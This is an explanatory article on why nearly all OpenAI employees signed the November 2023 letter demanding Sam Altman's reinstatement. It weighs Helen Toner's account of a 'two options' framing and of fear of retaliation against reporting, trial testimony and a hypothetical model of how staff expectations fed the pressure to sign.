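# Why OpenAI staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return: Helen Toner's account and the evidence

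## What was the staff letter, and what did Toner say about it?

On 20 November 2023 nearly all of the roughly 770 employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a letter to its board of directors. They demanded that the directors reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had fired three days earlier, and then resign. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. By the next night Altman had a deal to return. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to fire him, gave her explanation for the signatures in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that people inside the company heard OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that those with reason to distrust him were afraid to object.

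### From the firing to the return

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, and kept the nonprofit's board in control of the whole organization. The company recounted this history in its statement announcing Altman's dismissal, which TelecomTV reprinted as *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. Microsoft owned 49 percent of the for-profit arm, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but it had no seat on the board. Neither investors nor employees could vote on who ran OpenAI, though employees could leave.

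Six people sat on the board that November. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four make up the old board: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

On Friday 17 November these four fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Altman got the news on a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement. Brockman quit that evening, as did three senior researchers.

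Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate his return, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The old board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team, as Fortune (2023) reported. The offer extended to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report. So the employees who signed the letter on Monday morning had somewhere else to work. Other companies were recruiting them too. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, asked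 OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their pay.

The directors held out through Monday and, according to the same report, were prepared to test whether staff would really quit. Late that evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that talks on "mutually acceptable options" would resume in the morning. On Tuesday night the company announced an agreement in principle. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reported that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. At the end of the month Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in messages to staff, and Murati went back to her old job. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who kept a seat, and Altman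 and Brockman did not get theirs back at that point.

### What the staff signed

*OpenAI Coup* (D'Cruze, 2023) printed the short letter in full. The signatories first complained that "the process through which" the board had removed Altman and Brockman had put their own work at risk and shown that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. They also said that the board had never backed its allegations with written evidence, despite many requests, and that it had negotiated in bad faith. They objected that it had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. They reported that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

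The signatories did not praise Altman in the letter. They mentioned him when describing his dismissal, the Microsoft team he was to run and their demand for his return, but they did not judge his honesty or his record. Someone who thought poorly of him could have agreed with every line, provided they thought worse of the board. The wording alone does not show what the signatories privately felt, so it cannot establish that they signed out of devotion.

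Much of the letter also describes dealings between the directors and the leadership team. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* pointed out that the plan to bring Altman back came from that team. Most signatories cannot have been in those talks, so they had to rely on the executives who had been there to tell them what the board had said and refused to say. Several of those executives headed the list of names. Murati was first, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap second, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon third and Makanju sixth. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing on Friday and had since publicly apologised for his part in it, was twelfth.

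The letter demanded that all current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (Hurd, a former congressman, had earlier sat on OpenAI's board), and that Altman and Brockman be reinstated. The threat was less definite than most headlines made it. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where, they said, Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. In the next sentence they were firmer, writing "We will take this step imminently" unless the board gave way. The two sentences announced a conditional mass departure but committed no individual to leaving. Signing was a much smaller step than resigning, and because the board gave way, nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left.

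The number of signatures rose through Monday. WIRED first counted 490, as relayed in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 of approximately 770 employees by the afternoon. A fuller version of the WIRED story, which circulated as *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), reported more than 730, or "approximately 95 percent" of staff. The Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, gave the highest figure, 747 of 770 by the end of the day.

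That last count is 97.0 percent of the 770 employees, which leaves 23 who had not signed. The usual phrase, "over 95 percent", is therefore true but a little low. People probably kept using it because the 95 percent estimate was already circulating on Monday, before the count was complete, and because it was still true of any total of 732 or more. OpenAI was still using the phrase in 2024. Some early stories gave a much lower share because only about 500 people had signed when reporters wrote them.

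Between WIRED's first count and the last one, another 257 people signed, a third of the company. By the time they signed, nearly two thirds of their colleagues already had, and the press had reported it.

### Toner's answer on The TED AI Show

Toner left the board within two weeks of Altman's return and said little in public for months. On 28 May 2024 she shared a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), most of which is about AI policy. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her post, which said that she had recorded the interview a few weeks earlier and that it was her first long one since OpenAI's investigation of the affair had closed.

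Toner first explained why the old board had fired Altman. She said that he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board could no longer believe him. The host, Bilawal Sidhu, then observed that most of the staff had supported Altman's return, and asked, "Why was there so much pressure to bring him back?" Neither of them mentioned the letter in this exchange. Toner was explaining the pressure in general, and her listeners have inferred that her explanation also applies to the signatures. The inference is reasonable, since the letter was the largest single act of pressure from inside the company. Investors were also applying pressure. The Irish Times reported that venture capitalists were exploring legal action against the board and that Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was trying to arrange Altman's return, but in her answer Toner spoke only about people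 who worked at OpenAI.

There had been a lot of misreporting, she said, and "three big things" helped to make sense of what happened.

Toner's two-option account is that, from early on, people inside the company were given two choices: "Either Sam comes back immediately with no accountability" and with a new board of his own choosing, "or the company will be destroyed." She added that these had never been the only possibilities, and that the parties finally reached a settlement that was neither. But she understood why the prospect of destruction "got a lot of people to fall in line". Some, she said, were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, a planned sale of employees' shares to outside investors. Others loved their team, did not want to lose their job or cared about the work. She said plenty of people, including the directors, did not want OpenAI to fall apart.

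Toner's explanation already includes money, friendship and job security. Evidence that employees stood to gain from the share sale does not refute her, because she said so herself. She also explains why these different motives led employees to the same demand. An employee with shares to sell and one who only wanted to keep working with the same colleagues might disagree about Altman, but both needed him back if the alternative was no company.

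Toner also said the press had under-reported "how scared people are to go against Sam." According to her, Altman had retaliated against some employees for criticising him, and they were afraid of what he might do next. When colleagues began calling for his return to save the company, she said, it was very hard for "those people who had had terrible experiences" to object, because he could make their lives miserable if he stayed in power.

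Toner opened in general terms, but her explanation was fairly narrow: it covered why a group of people with bad experiences of Altman kept quiet. She did not say that most of the signatories signed out of fear. News reports blurred this distinction. *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, a Reuters story (Tong, 2024), reports that employees in general feared retaliation if they did not support Altman once his return looked likely. That is a broader claim than Toner's and would need much more evidence.

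Finally, Toner said Altman had been "actually fired" from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI, and that the firing had been hushed up. She also said that the management team at Loopt, the start-up he ran before that, had twice asked the board to dismiss him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She used this history to argue that the trouble at OpenAI had not come from "the personalities on the board". It serves as a defence of the old board's decision and, at most, as background to her claim about fear, but it does not explain why anyone at OpenAI wanted him back in November 2023.

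People often summarize Toner's position with two phrases she did not use, "false choice" and "not love for Altman". "False choice" is a fair paraphrase of her remark that there were other options, but "not love for Altman" is a looser one. The only love she mentioned was people's love for their team, and she never denied that some employees admired Altman and wanted him back for his own sake.

Toner was a director, never an employee, and had cast one of the four votes that the staff were protesting against. She is a first-hand witness to what the old board was willing to accept in the negotiations. She also had direct evidence that some people distrusted Altman. She told Sidhu that in October 2023 two executives had described their experiences with him to the directors, which they had not felt comfortable doing before, and had sent screenshots as support. But she gave no source for what staff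 were told after the firing. She said that the situation "was being portrayed" in a certain way, without specifying who portrayed it, to whom or in what setting. Sworn testimony about that weekend came later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner also had a stake in how the staff's support for Altman was explained, since the more of them willingly supported him, the worse the old board's judgement looks. Hetzner acknowledged that her criticisms of Altman, taken in isolation, could pass for "sour grapes".

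### What Taylor and Graham replied

The producers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript before publication and invited him to respond. Taylor, whom the staff had put forward in their letter and who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied instead, and Sidhu read his reply at the end of the episode. Taylor was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the directors did not fire Altman over how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told customers, partners and investors. He added that "over 95% of employees, including senior leadership," had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation.

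The figure does little to answer Toner on this question, because she was trying to explain why the staff overwhelmingly backed Altman's return and had not disputed that they did. Taylor did not deny that employees had heard what she described, or that some were afraid. His silence on these points does not mean he agreed, since a company chairman has good reasons not to argue the details with a former director in public. Altman said within days that he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection of events.

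*Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, reproduces a 2024 statement by Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator: "People have been claiming YC fired Sam Altman. That's not true." Graham wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and fellow founder, told Altman that if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. Graham added that they would also have been fine with Altman choosing Y Combinator.

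In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners had complained to Graham about Altman, and that Graham had told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham again denied that he and Livingston had removed Altman because the partners distrusted him. He recalled telling one partner that Altman, who had assured the founders that all the partners were happy, must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". He also told the magazine that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". Daring Fireball remarks that Graham never says in any of these replies that he considers Altman honest.

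According to the people Altman answered to, "fired" was the wrong word. Toner could have known that they rejected it, because Graham had objected to the word in the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, five months before the podcast came out. It is easier to believe that Altman left under some pressure. Being told to choose between two jobs is a kind of pressure, and the partners' complaints, if The New Yorker reported them correctly, would have added to it.

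The error does not directly weaken her explanation of the staff's behaviour, because neither the two-option account nor the claim about fear depends on the Y Combinator sentence. But it is a reason for caution about what she learned from others, since she took a contested story from the press, much of it from anonymous sources, and repeated it as settled fact. She must also have learned largely from others what employees were told in the days after the firing, so her word deserves less weight on that than on what went on inside the board.

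## Was the choice really between Altman's return and the company's collapse?

When Toner said that people inside OpenAI heard they had only two options, she was claiming that staff believed this, that somebody had told them so, and that it was untrue. Signatories have sworn that they feared the company's collapse, but much less is public about who gave them that idea. Whether they had only two options depends on how literally one takes Toner's wording and which day of the crisis one means.

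### What three signatories said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman's colleagues distrusted him, so the jury heard a lot about the week of the firing. Three of the witnesses had signed the staff letter.

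Sutskever testified on Monday 11 May. When a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself after voting to fire Altman, he said he had feared that the resulting instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, an Associated Press report, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) directly link the same fear to his signing of the letter. In the same testimony, he confirmed that he had written the 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and neither report includes a retraction.

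On Wednesday 6 May, in a week when Musk's side was presenting its witnesses, the jury watched a recording of Murati's deposition, her pre-trial questioning under oath. She said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and telling one person the opposite of what he told another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. She said that at the time "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

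Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell the next day. She had worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and left when the company dissolved her team. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), she told the jury that she had signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She said she had believed at the time that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

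Campbell imagined a different kind of collapse from the one Toner's word "destroyed" suggests. Most staff would still have had jobs and might have continued similar work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them. Nadella's offer to the whole staff had made this a real possibility, and few other companies could have made such an offer credibly. Nadella testified on the same day as Sutskever that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, had built supercomputers for it and held a licence to make commercial products from its technology. Staff who moved would have found much of what they needed already there.

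Microsoft's offer made leaving easier for anyone who only wanted to keep working with the same colleagues. For someone with Campbell's priorities, it made the alternative to Altman's return worse, because she could see that everyone would go to Microsoft. Nobody found out whether Microsoft would have hired them all, and some employees later called the threat to leave a bluff.

These witnesses are only three of the 747 people who had signed by Monday night, and they are far from a random sample. Sutskever and Murati were in or near the negotiations, and Campbell belonged to a small group that worked on safety. Musk's lawyers had no reason to look for people who signed just because they admired Altman. Each witness also had a motive for giving this explanation. Sutskever and Murati had both given the old board criticism of Altman before asking for him back, and fear for the company is perhaps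 the most creditable reason for that reversal. Campbell was testifying for the side attacking Altman. All three were recalling their state of mind more than a year later.

Their testimony shows that not every signature on the staff letter was a vote of confidence in Altman. People who distrusted him signed it, and so did someone who cared mainly about safety. Three witnesses are too few to establish how many of the other 744 signers reasoned as they did.

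### Who put the choice to the staff

In the testimony the press reported, none of the three named anyone who had told them that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman. Campbell spoke of her "understanding" but did not say where she got it.

The jury also saw parts of McCauley's deposition on 7 May. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." This account is secondhand, and the message differs from the one Toner described. Employees who got such a call would have learned that Altman considered his removal illegitimate, but not that the company was about to collapse. If the reports were accurate, Altman and Brockman were campaigning among the staff soon after the firing, which fits Toner's remark that the pressure began early. What they said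 about OpenAI's prospects is still unknown.

Sutskever came closer to confirming her account in his deposition on 1 October 2025. A lawyer asked him about the remark quoted in the staff letter, that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." He recalled a meeting where the executive team told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent, and saying so even more directly than the letter did.

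This is nearly the two-option account, without the parts about accountability and a board of Altman's choosing. It is stronger evidence for Toner's account than her podcast answer, because she was present when the executives made the argument. But they were making it to the directors, not to staff. They probably told their own teams something similar, and several of them signed a letter that passed Toner's reply on to the entire staff. Anyone who read that letter before signing learned that the company's destruction was under discussion and that at least one director might tolerate it.

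Private messages shown at the trial show some of how the leadership team used the letter. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an article for The Verge, that Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", since the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". So Altman was discussing when to deliver the letter after his dismissal, and Murati, the interim chief executive, regarded it as partly hers. Field calls Murati the first signatory, while Farrow and Marantz wrote in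 The New Yorker that she "eventually" signed. Her name headed the list, but that does not prove that she signed first or started the letter.

Farrow and Marantz also published texts in which Altman and Nadella worked on a joint statement. Altman suggested saying their top priority was "to save openai". Nadella preferred wording about making sure it "continues to thrive". Altman, at least, was willing to present the situation publicly as a rescue.

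Nobody seems to have published a memo, a Slack message or a trial exhibit in which a manager puts the two options to the staff, although the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial. Makanju's memo did go to employees, but nearly everyone had signed by the time she sent it. The lack of a document does not count heavily against Toner, because people did much of their talking that weekend by phone and in person, and she never said that there was a written message. Employees could also have inferred the two options on their own. Senior researchers had quit on Friday, rivals were recruiting, and on Monday there was a standing offer from Microsoft. There is good evidence that somebody told executives and directors about the two options, and it is plausible but still unproven that somebody told the staff at large.

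### How close the settlement came to Altman's terms

Toner argued that the choice was false because the outcome was neither of the two options. Taken literally, she was right, since Altman's return was not unconditional and the board was not totally new. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024. In the meantime, WilmerHale investigated the events around his firing. According to The New Yorker, the departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving.

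But Altman got much of what he wanted. Fortune (2023) reported as soon as the deal was announced that he had "secured a more favorable board". Farrow and Marantz later wrote that OpenAI's two new directors, Taylor and Summers, were chosen after close conversations with him. They quote a text in which he proposed to Nadella the board that OpenAI got, made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. McCauley said in her deposition that when Taylor had come up earlier as a possible director, she had worried that he would defer to Altman.

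When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed him on his conditions for returning. According to California Insider's summary, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Molo was arguing against Altman, but the text to Nadella supports the same point.

Taylor and Summers have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. This fits the texts, since Altman could propose names and the directors could accept them. Both sides had to agree, and the old board used its leverage to keep D'Angelo on the board and get an investigation. "Neither of those two options" is accurate, but someone who heard only that phrase would underestimate how close the outcome was to Altman's return with a board he approved of.

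The comparison also omits what mattered most to employees deciding whether to sign, which was whether OpenAI could survive under anyone except Altman. Most of them had little reason to care whether D'Angelo kept his seat. Because the settlement brought Altman back, it cannot show whether the company would have survived without him.

Other arrangements were at least under discussion. The old board had appointed Murati and then Shear. Sutskever testified in his deposition that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He said that he had been very unhappy about the idea and that the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. On Sunday, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he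 and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Later that night, when Murati told him how badly things were going, Altman wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". None of these options lasted long enough for anyone to see whether the company would have held together.

Toner herself has described the board's position in terms close to those she rejected. "Control Z, that's one option," she told The New Yorker, meaning the board could undo the firing. The other option was that "the company falls apart". The magazine places this choice after most employees had threatened to leave. Toner could consistently believe that OpenAI never needed Altman back on his own terms to survive, but that by then it probably needed him back on some terms. Her podcast answer did not distinguish between these claims.

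### How expecting a collapse can cause one

The claim that staff were choosing under a false impression has a further difficulty. OpenAI was in danger of collapsing mainly because so many of its employees were threatening to leave. If so, the people who signed on Monday were right about a danger that they were themselves creating.

Sutskever's testimony fits this. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. So on Friday, one of the best-placed people in the company did not foresee that removing Altman would make the company collapse, but by Monday he thought it would. The biggest change over the weekend was in how many people seemed ready to leave.

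The objection would fail if Microsoft or the investors had meant to abandon OpenAI under any other chief executive, because then staff would have faced a collapse they had not caused. Thrive put the tender offer on hold, but declining to buy employees' shares would not have cut off the company's funding. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft threatened to withdraw its computing power.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on expectations. Only the staff size is real. Suppose OpenAI has 770 employees and needs 400 of them to keep going. Among the staff, 150 will follow Altman wherever he goes, and 100 will never leave or sign anything. The other 520 would prefer a different chief executive. They rate a working OpenAI without Altman at 10, a working OpenAI with him at 7, a job at Microsoft at 4, and staying behind in a failed company at 0.

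If the 520 expect each other to stay, they have no reason to sign, because they can get the outcome they score at 10. If they expect each other to leave, they can't get that outcome, and Altman's return is the best one left. So they sign, and if the board refuses, they take the jobs at Microsoft.

| | The 520 expect each other to stay | The 520 expect each other to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the letter | 150 (19 percent) | 670 (87 percent) |
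| Staff remaining if Altman stays out | 620 | 100 |
| Does the company survive without him? | Yes | No |

Each employee has the same opinion of Altman in both columns. Most would rather have someone else, and in both columns the staff's expectations turn out to be correct. The company fails if more than 370 people leave, and 150 are leaving anyway. An employee will therefore stay if they expect 220 of the 520 to leave, but sign if they expect 221. A rumour, a phone call from a founder or a growing list of names could make that difference.

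The later signatures are hard to interpret. When WIRED first reported 490 names, 280 employees had not signed. With the invented threshold of 400, the company would already have been lost if those 490 meant what they said. Anyone still undecided could do little to prevent a collapse by holding out, but might help avert one by signing and adding to the pressure on the board.

It is not known how many departures would have caused OpenAI to collapse. Some employees were much harder to replace than others, so a few dozen departures from the right teams might have been enough. On Monday morning, Murati was worried about losing such people and asked Nadella for a public show of support so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk).

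Senior people had the most influence over what everyone else expected. On the day of the letter, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He had voted for the firing himself, so his threat gave junior researchers good reason to doubt that many others would stay.

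Murati might have pushed expectations the other way. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". According to Toner, Murati did not realize that her own support was a large part of what would legitimize the decision.

Toner, herself a director, gave staff a reason to think that the board might let OpenAI fail rather than give in, and so a reason to prepare to leave, when she told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Asked whether he had agreed with her at the time, Sutskever answered "definitely" no.

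The two-option message could therefore have been false on Friday night and close to true by Monday afternoon without anyone lying. Toner has a strong case that other outcomes were possible early on, but a weaker one if she means that the people who signed on Monday had misjudged the danger. Taylor's figure of over 95 percent is also a weak measure of support for Altman, since in the example the same workforce, with the same opinion of him, produces a figure of either 19 or 87 percent.

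## Did people sign because they were afraid or under pressure?

Toner claimed that fear made it hard for employees who had seen Altman retaliate to speak against his return. If she is right, that explains why his critics kept quiet while their colleagues organised, but not why anyone signed, because a frightened critic could have said nothing and not signed. By Monday night, 23 people had not signed, for whatever reason.

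An employee could also have felt pushed to sign without fearing Altman. A colleague might have begged them to add their name, or they might have worried about being one of the few missing from a list others could read. Either could happen under a chief executive who had never punished anyone, so evidence of such pressure does not confirm what Toner said about retaliation.

### How colleagues collected the names

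In December 2023 Business Insider spoke to unnamed current and former OpenAI employees about the threat to join Microsoft. A former employee who was still in touch with people inside called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Sohail reported in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, an article for the technology site Wccftech, that some employees also said they had felt pressure to sign. Neither article gives the number of people interviewed or specifies who applied the pressure and how.

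The employees had practical objections to Microsoft. One called it "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI equity they would lose. Another said Altman was "not the best CEO" but millions of dollars were at stake. They may have been bluffing only about where they would go. DailyAI adds that staff were ready to leave but hoped to join other AI start-ups.

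The person who called the letter a bluff had already left OpenAI and was presumably passing on what friends had said. If it was a bluff, pressure from colleagues is more likely. A threat of mass resignation works better the more people join it, so the organisers had a reason to chase the last few signatures. They could also truthfully tell anyone who hesitated that signing committed them to very little.

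Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that some people who hesitated received "imploring calls and messages from colleagues." They did not say how many people received them or name anyone involved. "Imploring" suggests pleading, which can be hard to resist but is different from a threat. The Irish Times reported that staff also put increasing pressure on Sutskever to change sides, and according to The New Yorker, Brockman's wife, Anna, approached him at the office and told him, "You're a good person—you can fix this."

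The New Yorker also reported that while Murati was interim chief executive, Altman told her people on his side were "going all out" to dig up damaging material about her and others who had turned on him. The magazine relied on a single anonymous source with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman said he did not recall it. If it happened, at least one signatory had a direct reason to fear Altman's side that week. But Murati spoke under oath of the danger to the company. By Sunday night, she and Altman were discussing by text when to deliver the letter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had frightened her into supporting it.

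### Standing out by not signing

When WIRED counted 490 signatures, 280 employees had not signed. That number fell to 68 when the count reached 702, and to 23 by the end of Monday. An employee who was afraid of standing out therefore had a stronger reason to sign as the day went on. The same fear cannot explain much about the first few hundred signatures, because most people had not signed yet and nobody could read anything into a missing name.

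The early signatures may have added to the pressure on other employees, even if nobody made a threat. Murati and several other executives signed early, and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, was among the first 505 signers. An employee who refused after that was disagreeing with the people who decided on promotions and handled complaints.

People who worried that not signing would be noticed had reason to worry. The New York Times obtained a copy of the letter with 702 names, and when several safety researchers left in the spring of 2024, a reporter checked it for missing names. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* listed six people who had since left and were not on that copy: Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders, Andrej Karpathy, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. Gizmodo acknowledged that some of them might have signed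 later.

However, a missing name was weak evidence of disloyalty. The shared document staff used for signing reportedly crashed, so names could take a long time to appear, and some people may have been away that weekend. An employee who did not want to sign had plausible excuses, at least while dozens of other names were missing too.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign is the best documented. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the company fired him in April 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not signed the letter "despite pressure to do so." He did not say who had pressured him.

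He had not sided with the old board, and by Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust. He objected to the letter because it did not call for an independent board. The signatories did ask for two new "lead independent directors", so he presumably meant that they had not asked for the whole board to be independent of management.

OpenAI told its staff that it had fired him for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments in 2023. He said that colleagues often shared ideas this way and that he had removed the sensitive material first. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. It also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation because he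 had not at first remembered who he had sent the document to. It further objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

Aschenbrenner had also had an earlier dispute with OpenAI over an internal memo he wrote, which argued that the company was badly protected against foreign theft of its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

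Aschenbrenner says that shortly before he was fired, a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". These questions are the strongest hint of a connection with the staff letter. Neither seems related to a document he had shared months earlier. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also highlighted the loyalty question. If he remembers the interview correctly, the company still cared about who had done what that November.

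Even so, Aschenbrenner did not say that OpenAI fired him for refusing to sign. He mentioned the refusal while listing the ways he had annoyed people. He may also have done much more during the crisis than refuse to sign, since Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissal for the technology news site The Information, described him as an ally of Sutskever. According to NDTV, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company did not dismiss him over the issues he had raised internally and with the board, a denial that covers the security memo but not the letter.

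A second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, lost his job at the same time, also for alleged leaking. His name was among the first 505 on the letter, so signing early did not protect him. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign, but his case cannot establish that OpenAI punished people for not signing, because a signer was dismissed over the same kind of allegation and there were several other grievances against Aschenbrenner.

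The formal warning fits Toner's claim about retaliation better than the dismissal does. If the employee's account is accurate, he took a concern to the directors and management reprimanded him for it. He dated the memo to 2023 without giving a month, so it is unclear whether the warning came before the staff letter. He also did not say that Altman ordered it. But colleagues who heard about such a warning could have concluded that siding with the board was risky.

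### What happened to the others

Leike and Karpathy were the most senior people who did not sign, according to Aschenbrenner. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign, so he too agreed with part of the letter. He stayed for another six months and then quit. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. Of the six people Gizmodo listed, Aschenbrenner is the only one OpenAI is known to have fired.

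An unofficial tally based on leaked versions of the letter counts departures up to September 2024. By then, at least 24 of the first 505 signatories had left (about 5 percent), as had at least 13 of the next 197 (about 7 percent) and at least 19 of the 68 employees whose names were missing at the last leak (28 percent). Employees who hadn't signed by the last leak were therefore almost six times as likely to leave as the first 505 signatories.

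This is what one would expect if OpenAI had made life difficult for people who did not sign, or if people who already had doubts about the company were slower to sign and quicker to leave. The second explanation has more support. Eleven of the 19 belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it, and OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024. The group of 68 also includes people who signed after the last leak. According to the Financial Times count, 45 of the 68 had signed by Monday night, and the tally does not separate them from the other 23.

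These departures all happened after 20 November 2023, so they could not have influenced anyone that day. They are relevant to whether fear would have been justified, but showing that employees were afraid at the time requires evidence of what they knew or had experienced by then.

### What staff could have known in November 2023

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. These barred them from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening". Vox then published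 company documents containing such terms and bearing his signature, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he had known.

The provision dated from 2019, as Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to staff quoted by the blogger Hasnain, so it was in force when the staff signed their letter. But employees usually saw the paperwork only when they left, and those who accepted it could not talk about it, though some staff may have heard from friends. Most of the people deciding whether to sign on 20 November probably did not know the terms existed, so the agreements are poor evidence that they were afraid.

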